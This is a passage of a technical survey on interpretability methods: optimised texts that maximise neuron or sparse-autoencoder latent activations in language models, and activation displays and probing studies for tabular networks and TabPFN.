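*Feature textualisation* drops the requirement that the result be a word. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, let the entries of x take any value and only afterwards compared the resulting vector with real words. They applied this to 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers, where a neuron is one of the 768 positions in a layer's output. Each input had room for a single word.

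The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron. The cosine between an optimised vector and its nearest word averaged 0.124. For comparison, the cosine between BERT's vectors is 0.67 for "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 for "sofa" and "unit". The nearest words are not useful as labels. For one neuron in the last layer, they were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

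Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, and that describing a neuron by its most activating word is unfaithful because it captures only about 3% of the neuron's potential. The first conclusion is plausible, but the 3% figure is less convincing. BERT never receives such vectors when it reads text, so an activation of 42.5 may never occur in use. The researchers also tested the best real word alone, and a whole sentence might activate the neuron much more strongly. They mention that the vectors may be equivalent to the static that appears when images are optimised without a regulariser.

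Groups of neurons gave clearer results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised a vector for the whole group. The word nearest to the optimised vector was never the original word with 10 neurons, but it was in 67% of cases with 250 neurons and 65% with 450. They acknowledge that this procedure is partly circular, because they used the word to choose the neurons. But it shows that the search can recover a word when the target contains enough information about it, much like the search that reproduced a whole layer.

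### Swapping one token at a time

More recent methods use only real tokens throughout the search. They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a way of swapping tokens that comes from research on adversarial prompts. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended it into *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization*, or EPO, which also tries to keep the text fluent. EPO maximises

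L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × (average of −ln p(next token))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The average is called the cross-entropy. It is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. For 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of English text, it averaged 3.7, about what a text would score if the model gave every token a chance of 1 in 40.

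The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency. Suppose a strange text has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 8, and a more natural one has an activation of 7 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.5, the strange text scores 6 and the natural one 5. With λ = 1, the strange text scores 2 and the natural one 3. No single value suits every unit, so EPO uses several at once. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, it works as follows.

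1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens each, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each text, calculate the gradient of L_λ with respect to the list x at every position. This gives an estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would help there. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one of the promising ones.
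4. Run all 256 copies through the model and measure their real activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ. The same copy can win more than once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts except one, so that the search can move in a new direction.

The gradient only helps to choose candidates, and step 4 measures how strongly each one excites the unit. A poor gradient estimate therefore wastes some candidates, but it can't make a bad text look good the way the blends did with BERT.

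The user gets a range of texts, from fluent ones to ones that strongly activate the unit. For one unit in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, the activation was 3.0 on a fairly natural text containing "hit on TV, streaming online or", and the highest activation was 3.6, on "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA". Most readers would learn more from the first text.

To show which tokens matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and displayed the results as coloured bars. The colour shows how far the activation falls with the worst replacement, and the height shows how far it falls with the best one. A tall bar means that even the best replacement lowers the activation a lot, so the exact token is important. In the units they displayed from layers 12 and 17, earlier words mattered, while a unit in layer 2 depended mainly on the end of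 the text.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in more detail, running EPO 60 times from different random texts. These are some of the endings of the texts it found:

| End of the text | Activation | Cross-entropy of the text |
|---|---|---|
| a specific frequency, so for example | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| the previous price (ie example, if | 6.7 | 3.8 |
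| with Source (For exampl, | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| apart used number (so for example | 10.1 | 7.7 |

The neuron also responds to "eg", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". A corpus search could find "exmaple" only if the corpus were large enough to contain it in a suitable context. Combinations such as "ie example, if" are less likely to turn up. They suggest that the neuron adds separate signals for "i.e.", "example" and "if". Ordinary sentences wouldn't reveal this because they rarely contain all three.

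But the highest activation varied a great deal between runs, from 2.4 in the worst to 10.2 in the best. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, the peak ranged from 0 to 8.6. Many unrelated texts can produce activations of up to 5 in this neuron, and it responds mainly to phrases about examples only above that level. Someone who did a single run and got a peak of 2.4 therefore couldn't tell from it that the neuron responds to such phrases.

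One reason is that EPO changes only one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, adding either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rarely adds the second. Other neurons remain unclear even when the search succeeds. EPO found texts that activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 more strongly than the best dataset example did, but they contained words like "modules", list numbers and the word "depending", with no obvious connection.

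### Tests on many latents

The latents of sparse autoencoders are more promising targets, since each one is supposed to have a single meaning. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) collected 205 latents for comparing methods and reported detailed results for 102 from the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They also developed two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o periodically suggests new texts based on the best ones so far. In EPO-Inpainting, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random selection of the others, and a second language model fills in the rest.

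The comparison used the highest activation each method achieved with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Standard EPO beat the top-activating examples from a corpus on about 95% of the latents. It also beat GPT-4o on 97%, even though GPT-4o was given those examples and a written description of the latent. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60%.

These results depend on a generous definition of fluency. A cross-entropy of 9 means that the model typically gives each token a chance of about 1 in 8,000. Thompson and colleagues treated texts as reasonably ordinary only below 6, and all but one of the strangest texts for their "example" neuron would pass a limit of 9. Graham and colleagues checked their measure against five people's ratings of 80 texts from another task and found close agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This supports using cross-entropy to compare texts, but it doesn't show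 that a text with a score of 8 is natural. The sizes of the improvements also need caution, because the researchers divided activations by the highest one in the corpus, which should give corpus examples at most 1, yet one reaches 35.

Some of the individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. For one latent, GPT-4o followed a misleading description on Neuronpedia and wrote texts that activated the latent only weakly. Texts optimised with EPO showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". For another latent, the corpus examples were about recent celebrities, but the optimised texts produced higher activations by mentioning famous people from the past.

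Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, compared methods on 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers of the same model. Their method, ADAPT, first builds texts from single tokens by repeatedly adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeping the texts that activate the latent most. It then swaps tokens, choosing about half of the swaps using the gradient and the rest using the model's predictions. It keeps its texts in three groups so that small variations on one good text can't replace all the others.

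ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and than EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The two studies don't really conflict, because they compared the methods differently. *ContextBench* excluded gibberish, which most of GCG's texts are. Cardoso and colleagues counted all texts and gave GCG six independent starts, while EPO's candidates tend to be variations on the same text.

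Cardoso and colleagues also examined why these searches are unreliable. Swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of candidate swaps, although the largest improvements were more common near the top. In 62% of comparisons, starting from a readable text gave a better result than starting from random tokens. Even repeated runs of GCG from the same text ended with different activations, and the median gap was 20% of the latent's highest activation in the corpus.

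### Does fluent text help people?

EPO and its later versions rest on the assumption that fluent texts are easier to understand. To test this, Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author of the paper, rate optimised texts for 60 latents. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, some top-activating examples and three texts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. Scores ran from 1 (no recognisable pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples).

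The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than the others. GCG's texts were rated higher when their activation was higher, with a correlation of 0.645. In a separate experiment on 50 mostly difficult latents, a stronger fluency penalty led to lower activations. So for these latents, finding the right token seems to have helped readers more than producing smoother sentences. This makes sense for a latent that responds to a single word, because readers can recognise the word even in gibberish.

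However, the study doesn't show that fluency is useless. It tested only one strength of penalty, and ADAPT applies a penalty in its later rounds. The raters also already had an explanation of the latent, so they were judging whether a text fitted a known meaning, which is much easier than discovering the meaning from the text. Finding patterns that the corpus examples missed is one of the main reasons for constructing texts, but a text that clearly showed such a pattern would score 4 instead of 5.

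### Constructed texts and real examples

Thompson and colleagues claim higher activations as one advantage of constructed texts, but much of this advantage disappears when the text has to be ordinary. They tested EPO on 350 random directions in Pythia-12B's running vector and compared it with a search of 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached higher activations when there was no limit on cross-entropy, but the corpus search reached slightly higher ones when the limit was 6. The result depends on the target, since for the "example" neuron, EPO's activations at a cross-entropy of 4 were still 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the best examples from 500 million tokens.

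Cardoso and colleagues argue that constructed texts also help to separate properties that occur together in a corpus, such as a topic and the language in which people usually write about it. For example, the optimised texts for the visual half of Imaginet rarely contained the "a" and "and" that fill the captions. But an optimised text can introduce new coincidences. In "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", it is unclear whether "fangs" contributes anything. Replacing each word in turn would answer this, and the same check works on real sentences.

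A constructed text can also excite units that are rarely active together in a corpus. Cardoso and colleagues optimised a text for two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and the result included "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Some pairs of latents could not be excited together because each needed a different token in the same position.

Like lists of top examples, these methods all concentrate on the highest activations and leave out the middle of the range. Different random starts can reveal more than one meaning, but only by chance. Thompson and colleagues suggest rewarding differences between texts, as researchers have done with images.

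The amount of computation depends on how many units somebody wants to study. A corpus search takes a lot of computation, but a single pass can collect examples for thousands of units. Optimisation has to start again for each one. An EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so the 60 runs for the "example" neuron would take more than three hours. The runs on Gemma 2 2B took about 80 seconds each. At that speed, one run for each of the 16,384 latents in a sparse autoencoder would take about 15 days, and a latent often needs more than one run.

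Lists of real examples are therefore still the better starting point for a large collection of latents. Optimisation is more useful when a particular latent matters and there is already a description of it to test, as with the latent for the number "1". Several runs from different starting texts might reveal a strong activation that the description doesn't predict. If they find none, this only weakly supports the description, because the search may have missed one.

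## Summaries by column and by group of rows in tabular models

Most displays for tabular networks summarise a unit's activation over many rows, either by column or by group of rows, because named columns are easy to vary and to group by. Both kinds of summary are simple enough to calculate by hand for the loan network's unit h = max(0, 2d − i − 1), where d is the number of debts and i is the income in tens of thousands.

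### Column profiles

A *column profile* shows how a unit's average activation changes as one column changes. For each value v, a program sets every applicant's debts to v, keeps their real incomes, and averages the results:

profile(v) = average over all rows r of h(d = v, i = i_r)

For two applicants with incomes of 3 and 5, the profile is:

| Debts | h at income 3 | h at income 5 | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
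| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Applying the same calculation to the model's output instead of a unit's activation gives a partial dependence plot, a common way to study a model without looking inside it.

The average can hide differences between rows. For the applicant with the lower income, h rises by 2 for every debt after the second, and for the other applicant it starts rising one debt later. The average profile rises by 1 and then by 2, which matches neither applicant. A unit that rises with debts for half the applicants and falls equally fast for the other half would have a flat profile. Drawing a thin line for each row behind the average makes these differences visible.

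Correlated columns cause a different problem. Suppose all the bank's applicants with an income of 3 have one or two debts, and all with an income of 5 have three or four. The profile still includes an applicant with an income of 3 and four debts, although there is nobody like this in the data. In a large network, training may have barely constrained the activations on such rows.

One could instead average only the real rows with each number of debts. This avoids invented applicants, but it can make a unit seem to depend on a column that it ignores. The loan network's other unit, g = max(0, i − 2), doesn't use debts at all:

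| Debts | Profile of h | h in real rows | Profile of g | g in real rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The profile of g is correctly flat, but in the real rows g seems to rise with debts because people with more debts earn more in this example. A useful display would draw both the profile, which better shows what the unit computes, and the average of real rows, which better shows when the unit is active in practice. It would also mark the combinations of values that never occur.

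### Models that consist of their curves

For some models, the curves for each column are not a summary but the model itself. An *additive model* calculates

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each function f uses a single column. Each f can be a small neural network, as in the neural additive models that Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Somebody who plots every f has plotted the whole model. To calculate a score, a reader can look up the height of each curve and add them.

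In an additive model, a column's profile of the score is that column's own curve plus a constant, because averaging over the other columns adds the same amount at every value of the column. Correlations between columns don't distort it. No sum of such curves can reproduce h, because a third debt adds 2 to h at an income of 3 and nothing at an income of 5. Reproducing h would require a term for debts and income together, which a coloured grid could show.

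Correlated columns still affect what an additive model learns. If two columns are equal in every row, the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give the same predictions but different curves. Each plot would accurately show what its model learned, but neither would show which column matters in the world.

### Group matrices

A *group matrix* has one row for each group of cases and one column for each unit, and each cell holds the unit's mean activation in the group. In the first section's table of four applicants, the risk scores were 1, −3, −2.5 and 1.5. If the bank refuses anyone with a score above zero, the matrix is:

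| Group | Mean h | Mean g |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Approved | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| More than three debts | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Three debts or fewer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The value of g differs more between refused and approved applicants than between those with many and few debts. For h, the two comparisons give identical numbers, so the matrix can't show whether h is more closely related to debts or to the decision. The mean of 1.5 for approved applicants also matches neither applicant's value, since h is 0 for one and 3 for the other.

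A program can fill in the matrix with one matrix multiplication and a division. Let A contain the activations, with a row for each case and a column for each unit. Let S have a row for each case and a column for each group, with a 1 where the case belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Then SᵀA gives the total activation of every unit in every group, and dividing each row by the size of its group gives the means. The groups can overlap, as they do here.

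### ActiVis

Kahng and colleagues built ActiVis, a tool they developed at Facebook, around a matrix of this kind. They started in April 2016 and revised the tool for about a year in design sessions with Facebook staff. Some staff preferred to study groups, such as articles on one topic, because single rows with thousands of numerical columns were too hard to interpret. Others had collections of test cases they knew well. The matrix therefore shows each single case or group on its own line, with darker circles for stronger activations.

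The first version showed only one case at a time, so users couldn't compare cases. The second let them compare cases but showed every layer at once, which was overwhelming for a model with nearly a hundred operations. In the final version, the user picks a layer from a diagram of the model and can sort its units by their mean activation in one group. Sorting makes it easier to see which other lines of the matrix follow the same pattern. A separate panel lists correctly and incorrectly classified cases, and clicking on one adds it to the matrix.

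The paper illustrates the tool with an imaginary user, Susan, and a real dataset of 5,500 questions in six categories. Her network should label "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as a question about a number, but it labels many such questions as requests for a description. She notices that these questions often begin with "What is", and adds all the questions that do to the matrix as a group. Their mean activations show no clear pattern. She suspects that the network hasn't learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question, and trains new versions that take longer phrases into account.

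Her suspicion is reasonable, but the matrix doesn't establish it. A group that mixes two kinds of question could have an unclear average even if the network separated them perfectly, just as the approved applicants' mean of 1.5 came from a 0 and a 3. Splitting the group by the correct category would be a better check. If the two halves still looked alike, the network probably wasn't separating them in that layer.

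The staff also noticed this weakness of averages, and one researcher asked for more than the mean. Kahng and colleagues tried showing each unit's variance and distribution, but others warned that these could also mislead because they miss patterns across several units. The team added a scatterplot of the cases instead.

For tables, the paper describes another imaginary user, this one based on conversations with several teams. Alice ranks content with a network that uses thousands of numerical columns and billions of training rows. She picks 50 columns she knows are important and makes a group of rows for each category or range of values in them. One unit is highly active in a single group, which suggests the unit may be useful for prediction. Many other units have activations close to zero in every group, so she tries smaller networks, and some of them perform better.

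The three people who used the finished tool in recorded sessions all worked with text. One of them found units that were never active and decided to change her training settings. The paper shows that engineers could form ideas with the matrix, but Kahng and colleagues didn't test whether those ideas were right or whether the matrix works for tables. The paper does show that the method scales well, since filling in the matrix takes about as long as testing the model, and they tried it on a dataset with five million training cases.

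### Optimised rows

An analyst can also search for the row that makes a unit most active. If debts can go up to 10 and income down to 0, the search ends at ten debts and no income, where h = 20 − 0 − 1 = 19. The bank may never have had such an applicant. With a limit of five debts, the maximum was 9, so the result depends mostly on the limits the analyst chooses.

Searches go to extremes because networks made of weighted sums and max(0, ·) are piecewise linear. Within a piece, each extra debt changes the activation by the same amount, so the search continues until it reaches another piece or a limit. Larger networks have more pieces, and a unit may have its maximum somewhere in the middle, but nothing guarantees this.

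The simplest constraint is to allow only values that occur in the data, including whole numbers for debts and existing categories for columns such as region. This still allows strange combinations. *Learned Features* mentions another constraint from image work, which is to allow only small changes to the input. For a table, one can start from a real row x₀ and maximise

h(x) − λ |x − x₀|²

From the applicant with four debts and an income of 3, with λ = 1, the best row is d = 5 and i = 2.5, where h rises from 4 to 6.5. Debts have changed by 1 and income by −0.5, in the same two-to-one proportion as their weights in h. The row with ten debts and no income can't reveal the weights, because any unit that rises with debts and falls with income has its maximum there. (The penalty again requires columns with comparable scales.)

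This penalty ignores correlations. If debts and income usually rise together, more debts with less income is an unlikely combination. A better measure of how unusual a change is uses the columns' covariance matrix Σ:

h(x) − λ (x − x₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x₀)

With variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and λ = 1, the search ends at d = 4.6 and i = 3.3, where h = 4.9. Income has gone up, although income lowers h. Adding debts raises h more than the extra income lowers it, and the combination remains plausible. (A real applicant can't have 4.6 debts, so one would also have to round.)

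The more realistic row could therefore mislead someone who wants to know how income affects the unit. The first penalty is better for showing what the unit computes, and the second for describing an applicant who might exist. With either penalty, it helps to print the starting row beside the optimised one and to repeat the search from several applicants.

### Turning rows into images

Some researchers convert each row of a table into a small image so they can use a convolutional network. The brightness of a pixel represents the value of a column, and an algorithm determines where each column goes in the image.

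DeepInsight, which Alok Sharma and colleagues published in 2019, places columns on a plane so that those with similar values across the rows are close together. It then lays a grid of pixels over the plane. If several columns land on the same pixel, it averages them. IGTD (Image Generator for Tabular Data), which Yitan Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, gives every column its own pixel. It ranks all pairs of columns by how different they are and all pairs of pixels by how far apart they are. It then swaps columns to reduce

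error = Σ |R_jk − Q_jk|

where R_jk is the rank of columns j and k, and Q_jk is the rank of their two pixels. If debts and missed payments are the most similar pair in a table, they should end up next to each other.

The network's activations then form maps that one can lay over the image, as with photographs. A bright patch means that the unit responds to the columns that the algorithm put there, rather than to something at a physical location, as it would in a photograph. The patch may still be informative because neighbouring columns tend to be correlated. For example, a patch over an applicant's debts, missed payments and overdrafts could suggest financial trouble. The reader needs the column names on the map to see this.

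The shape of a patch means even less, because a mirrored layout would fit the distances between columns equally well, and a different sample of rows can produce a different arrangement. Placing many columns on a plane also makes neighbours of some unrelated ones, and a convolutional unit that covers several pixels combines their values. One way to test an interpretation is to retrain the network with another layout. If the same columns are bright, the interpretation is less likely to be an accident of the arrangement.

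### What an activation depends on in TabPFN

Instead of training a network for each table, one can now use a *tabular foundation model*, a transformer pretrained on large numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. The model takes a table of labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

The value of h depends only on the applicant, but an activation in a tabular foundation model also depends on the labelled rows. The same applicant produces different activations when the bank supplies last year's loans as the labelled rows instead of this year's. Each column profile or group matrix in this section is therefore valid only for the labelled table used to compute it.

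TabPFN is the family of models that researchers have studied most. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, describe how version 2 works. It gives every cell of the table its own vector, including the cell with the label, and fills in a dummy label for the new row. For 100 past loans with two columns and a label, plus one new applicant, this makes 101 × 3 = 303 vectors. Each has 192 numbers, so every layer outputs 58,176 activations. (The released models put columns into small groups, so one vector may represent several columns.)

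Each layer has two kinds of attention. Attention within a column lets the new applicant's income cell draw on the other applicants' incomes, and attention within a row lets the label cell draw on the applicant's own debts and income. After the last layer, the model converts the new applicant's label cell into a prediction.

TabICL, a competing model, first compresses each row into a single vector. Its main transformer then works on whole rows. The newest TabPFN has moved to a similar design, as the comparison in *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) shows:

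| Model | Parameters | Layers in the main part | Numbers per vector | The main part works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 7.24 million | 12 | 192 | Cells |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 10.72 million | 24 | 192 | Cells |
| TabPFN-3 | 53 million | 24 | 512 | Rows |
| TabICL | 27.05 million | 12 | 512 | Rows |

In the older TabPFN models, one could colour each cell of a table by a unit's activation, much like the words of a text. This is harder in models that compress each row, because after compression they have no separate activation for a single column such as income.

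Nearly all studies of tabular models are from 2026, and most report measurements, such as a probe's accuracy at each layer. The exception is ConceptTracer, a tool for browsing units.

### Neurons and diagnoses

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for neurons in TabPFN that respond to a single concept. It uses emergency-department records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, and takes the patients' diagnosis codes as concepts. The neurons are the 192 positions of a vector in each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in total.

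For each neuron and diagnosis, they measured mutual information, which is high if knowing one tells you a lot about the other. They then calculated

surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least this much information about the diagnosis)

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / total surprisal for all diagnoses

A neuron with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three diagnoses has a selectivity of 6/8 = 0.75 for the first. The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. The best neuron was statistically significant for two of the four outcomes. They conclude that they found no neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

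Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner's follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (2026), is an interactive display that plots each pair of a neuron and a diagnosis as a point, with the strength of the association on one axis and its selectivity on the other. A user can view the whole network, a layer, a single neuron or a single diagnosis. By default, the display hides pairs that aren't significant. It tests significance by shuffling the patients' diagnoses many times and checking how often chance produces an equally strong result.

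When Knauer and colleagues applied the test to a newer TabPFN with 24 layers, fewer than 1% of the neurons passed. One neuron in layer 22 was associated with diseases of the circulatory system. In patients with these diseases, the four input columns most closely related to its activation included heart-rhythm disorders and high blood pressure. They consider this consistent with the neuron combining related columns. But both conditions are circulatory diseases, so the neuron could also be passing on information from the input without forming a broader concept. Changing the neuron's activation would show whether it affects the prediction.

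The dashboard's scales also need care, because selectivity is a share of the total over all diagnoses on the list and so tends to be higher for a short list. The study used 24 broad categories and 354 specific codes, and the broad categories formed a separate cluster with higher values. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that TabPFN is more selective for broad concepts.

The diagnoses that stand out also differ between the two studies. Transport accidents gave the best pair for three of the four outcomes in the first study, but they aren't among the best pairs in the second, where mental disorders are prominent. The second study used a newer model, a different measure of association and only diagnoses with at least 100 cases. Any of these differences could explain the change, so the labels of individual neurons are still tentative.

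### Finding the layer where the answer appears

Several studies measure how early in its layers a tabular model reaches its answer. The logit lens applies a model's final decoder to an earlier layer. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) adapted it to six tabular models in *Is One Layer Enough?*. The original decoder worked badly on early layers, so they trained a separate decoder for each layer on artificial tables. They stopped each model after each layer and evaluated its predictions on 49 real two-class datasets.

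With these decoders, all six models gave good predictions from early layers, well before they did with the original decoder. This measures what a new decoder can extract, and the decoder may do some of the computation itself, so it doesn't show that the model has finished by that layer. Balef and colleagues also found that later layers still improved some models' predictions.

Skipping an early layer usually hurt performance most, while skipping a middle or late one often had little effect. In many cases, performance fell just after the missing layer and recovered a few layers later. This self-repair complicates the usual test of a display, which is to remove a unit and see how the output changes. A small change may mean that the unit does nothing, or that later layers have compensated for its absence.

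To see how much the layers differ, Balef and colleagues trained a small model that runs one layer up to six times. It performed about as well as a model with six separate layers, with about 20% of the parameters. A model that ran a single layer only once was clearly worse. They describe this as a small-scale result that may not apply to larger models.

Studies of TabPFN v2 seem to disagree about the layer at which linear probes become accurate. Aviral Gupta and colleagues could read the answers to simple arithmetic problems with a linear probe from layer 5, and with the logit lens from about layer 8. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe stayed near chance until layer 8, then jumped from 47% to 78% accuracy at layer 9.

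The choice of training rows may explain much of the gap. Biloš and colleagues trained their probe on the labelled rows and tested it on the new ones. Balef and colleagues avoided this in their own probes because the vectors of labelled rows already contain the labels. A probe trained on those vectors could learn to read the supplied label, which new rows don't have. If the probe of Biloš and colleagues did this, the jump at layer 9 shows when the vectors of new rows start to resemble those of labelled rows, and information about the new rows' class could be present earlier. The datasets also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

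### Votes and class averages

Biloš and colleagues also asked how the models turn their activations into predictions, using 49 classification datasets with up to ten classes. For TabPFN v2, a weighted vote among the labelled rows came close. The rule takes the attention weights αⱼ from the new row to each labelled row j at layer 9 and calculates

p(class c) = sum of αⱼ over labelled rows of class c

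Suppose a model is predicting whether a bank will refuse a new applicant. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to a past applicant whom the bank refused and divides the rest among approved ones, the vote gives a 90% chance of refusal. Real weights are about this concentrated, and the row with the highest weight gets 0.925 on average. When Biloš and colleagues made the weights at layer 9 equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

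A different rule fits TabICLv2. This rule assigns a new row to the class whose labelled rows have the nearest average final vector. In the loan network's group matrix, the class averages are (3.5, 0.5) for refused applicants and (1.5, 3.5) for approved ones. A new applicant with three debts and an income of 2 has the activation vector (3, 0), which is 0.7 from the first average and 3.8 from the second, so the rule predicts a refusal.

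Biloš and colleagues applied both rules to each model, including a third called Mitra:

| Model | Its own accuracy | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

These results suggest using a different display for each model. For TabICLv2, a group matrix with one line per class contains nearly everything needed to reproduce the model's classifications. The same matrix for TabPFN v2 would look equally reasonable but predict the model's answers badly, so a better display would list the labelled rows with the largest weights at layer 9, next to their labels. A loan officer could then see which past applicants most influenced the vote.

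Both rules are simplifications. The vote is five points less accurate than TabPFN v2, and it follows the model's probabilities less closely when there are many classes. Biloš and colleagues say the rules describe the models' behaviour, not every internal step. No simple rule worked for TabICLv2's predictions of numerical values.

They also found that TabPFN v2's activations depend on the order of the columns, because the model adds a positional signal to each group of columns. Setting part of this signal to zero made both the order of the groups and the order of the columns within a pair irrelevant, without reducing accuracy. Anyone displaying the activations could make this change first, so that the arbitrary column order has less influence on the picture.

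### Interventions on attention heads

An attention map alone can give the wrong idea of which heads matter. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied the three heads that pass information between columns in each layer of TabPFN-2.5. It used the version that predicts numbers, which has 18 layers, and tested it on two artificial problems. In the first, y = a × b + c, and in the second, y was the square of the sum of all 50 columns.

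They removed one head at a time and measured the change in the prediction in standard deviations, σ. In the first problem, head 2 had the largest effect, 0.076σ at layer 0, about five times that of any other head at any layer. Head 0 was almost equally selective at layer 0, where both heads scored 0.22 on a scale where low values mean concentrated attention. Yet removing head 0 there had almost no effect. The two heads would look similarly focused on an attention map, and only removing them shows that their effects differ.

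In the second problem, head 2 again had the largest effect, 0.074σ, but at layer 16. The paper tentatively suggests that the important layer depends on how complex the problem is. However, head 2 still had an effect of 0.066σ at layer 0 in the second problem, so its role there had hardly changed. It is hard to conclude more from two artificial problems.

They also tried *patching*, which means running the model on a normal and an altered input and copying activations from the first run into the second. Copying any whole layer almost fully restored the normal prediction. This is not very informative, since a whole layer carries everything the later layers receive. Copying single heads had smaller effects, and late in the model it sometimes moved the prediction further from the normal one, perhaps because a head's output from one run does not fit with the rest of the activations in the other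 run.

### Properties of a whole table

Some probes look for properties of the labelled table instead of a single row. Aviral Gupta and colleagues gave TabPFN v2 tables that followed the rule z = αx + βy, and tried to recover α and β from its activations. When they used a separate table for each pair of coefficients and pooled the results, the probes performed poorly. They then combined the tables into one, with an extra column that indicated which pair of coefficients applied. The probes worked well on this combined table, and improved sharply at layer 6.

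The second result is weaker than it looks because the extra column identifies the coefficients. A probe can therefore succeed just by matching each row to its original table and looking up that table's values, and the researchers suspect this happened. They have better evidence that the model calculates intermediate results. For z = a × b + c, a linear probe recovered the product a × b from the middle layers but less well from later ones, as expected if the model calculates the product before the sum.

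In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used tables whose labels followed sine waves, and tested whether a single linear probe could recover the wave's frequency across many tables. For each table, they averaged the final vectors over the rows to predict, which amounts to a group matrix with one group. The probe on these averages recovered the frequency with an R² of 0.993 for TabPFN-2.5 (1 would be perfect) and at least 0.95 for the other six models.

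Comparisons with untrained networks show why the type of probe matters. In one small model with random weights, a more complex probe recovered the frequency with an R² of at least 0.99, while a linear probe reached only 0.18. The complex probe's success was therefore weak evidence of what the model had learned. Training made the frequency available in a simple form.

It is unclear why frequency was readable across tables when coefficients were not. The models may store them differently, but the methods also differed. Gupta and colleagues joined the activations of all rows and cells into one long vector, so the same position in the probe's input held different rows in different tables. Averaging over rows removes this problem. Repeating the search for coefficients with averaged vectors would help separate the two explanations.

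Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions. In a small model trained only on tables generated by decision trees, they copied 16 of the 192 directions from a run on one wave to a run on another. They measured

effect = 1 − (distance from the second prediction after copying / distance before copying)

where distance is the mean squared difference and the second prediction is the one for the wave that supplied the copied values. Copying the 16 directions most closely related to frequency gave an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions.

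Real tables have no known frequency, so the experiment on them used the directions along which TabPFN-2.5's activations varied most. It covered eight pairs of datasets with between 5 and 499 columns. In seven pairs, copying 64 of the 192 directions at layer 12 transferred 85% to 95% of the effect of copying all 192. In the other pair, it transferred 59%. Random sets of 64 transferred at most 35%. A display could therefore show only the 64 chosen directions and still cover most of the labelled table's influence on the predictions, although the experiment doesn't show what those directions mean.

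## Projections of activation vectors

A projection shows each activation vector as a point in two or three dimensions, usually so that inputs with similar activations are close together. It needs only the vectors, not word order, column names or pixel positions, so the same program can handle sentences, loan applications and photographs.

### Elman's trees and paths

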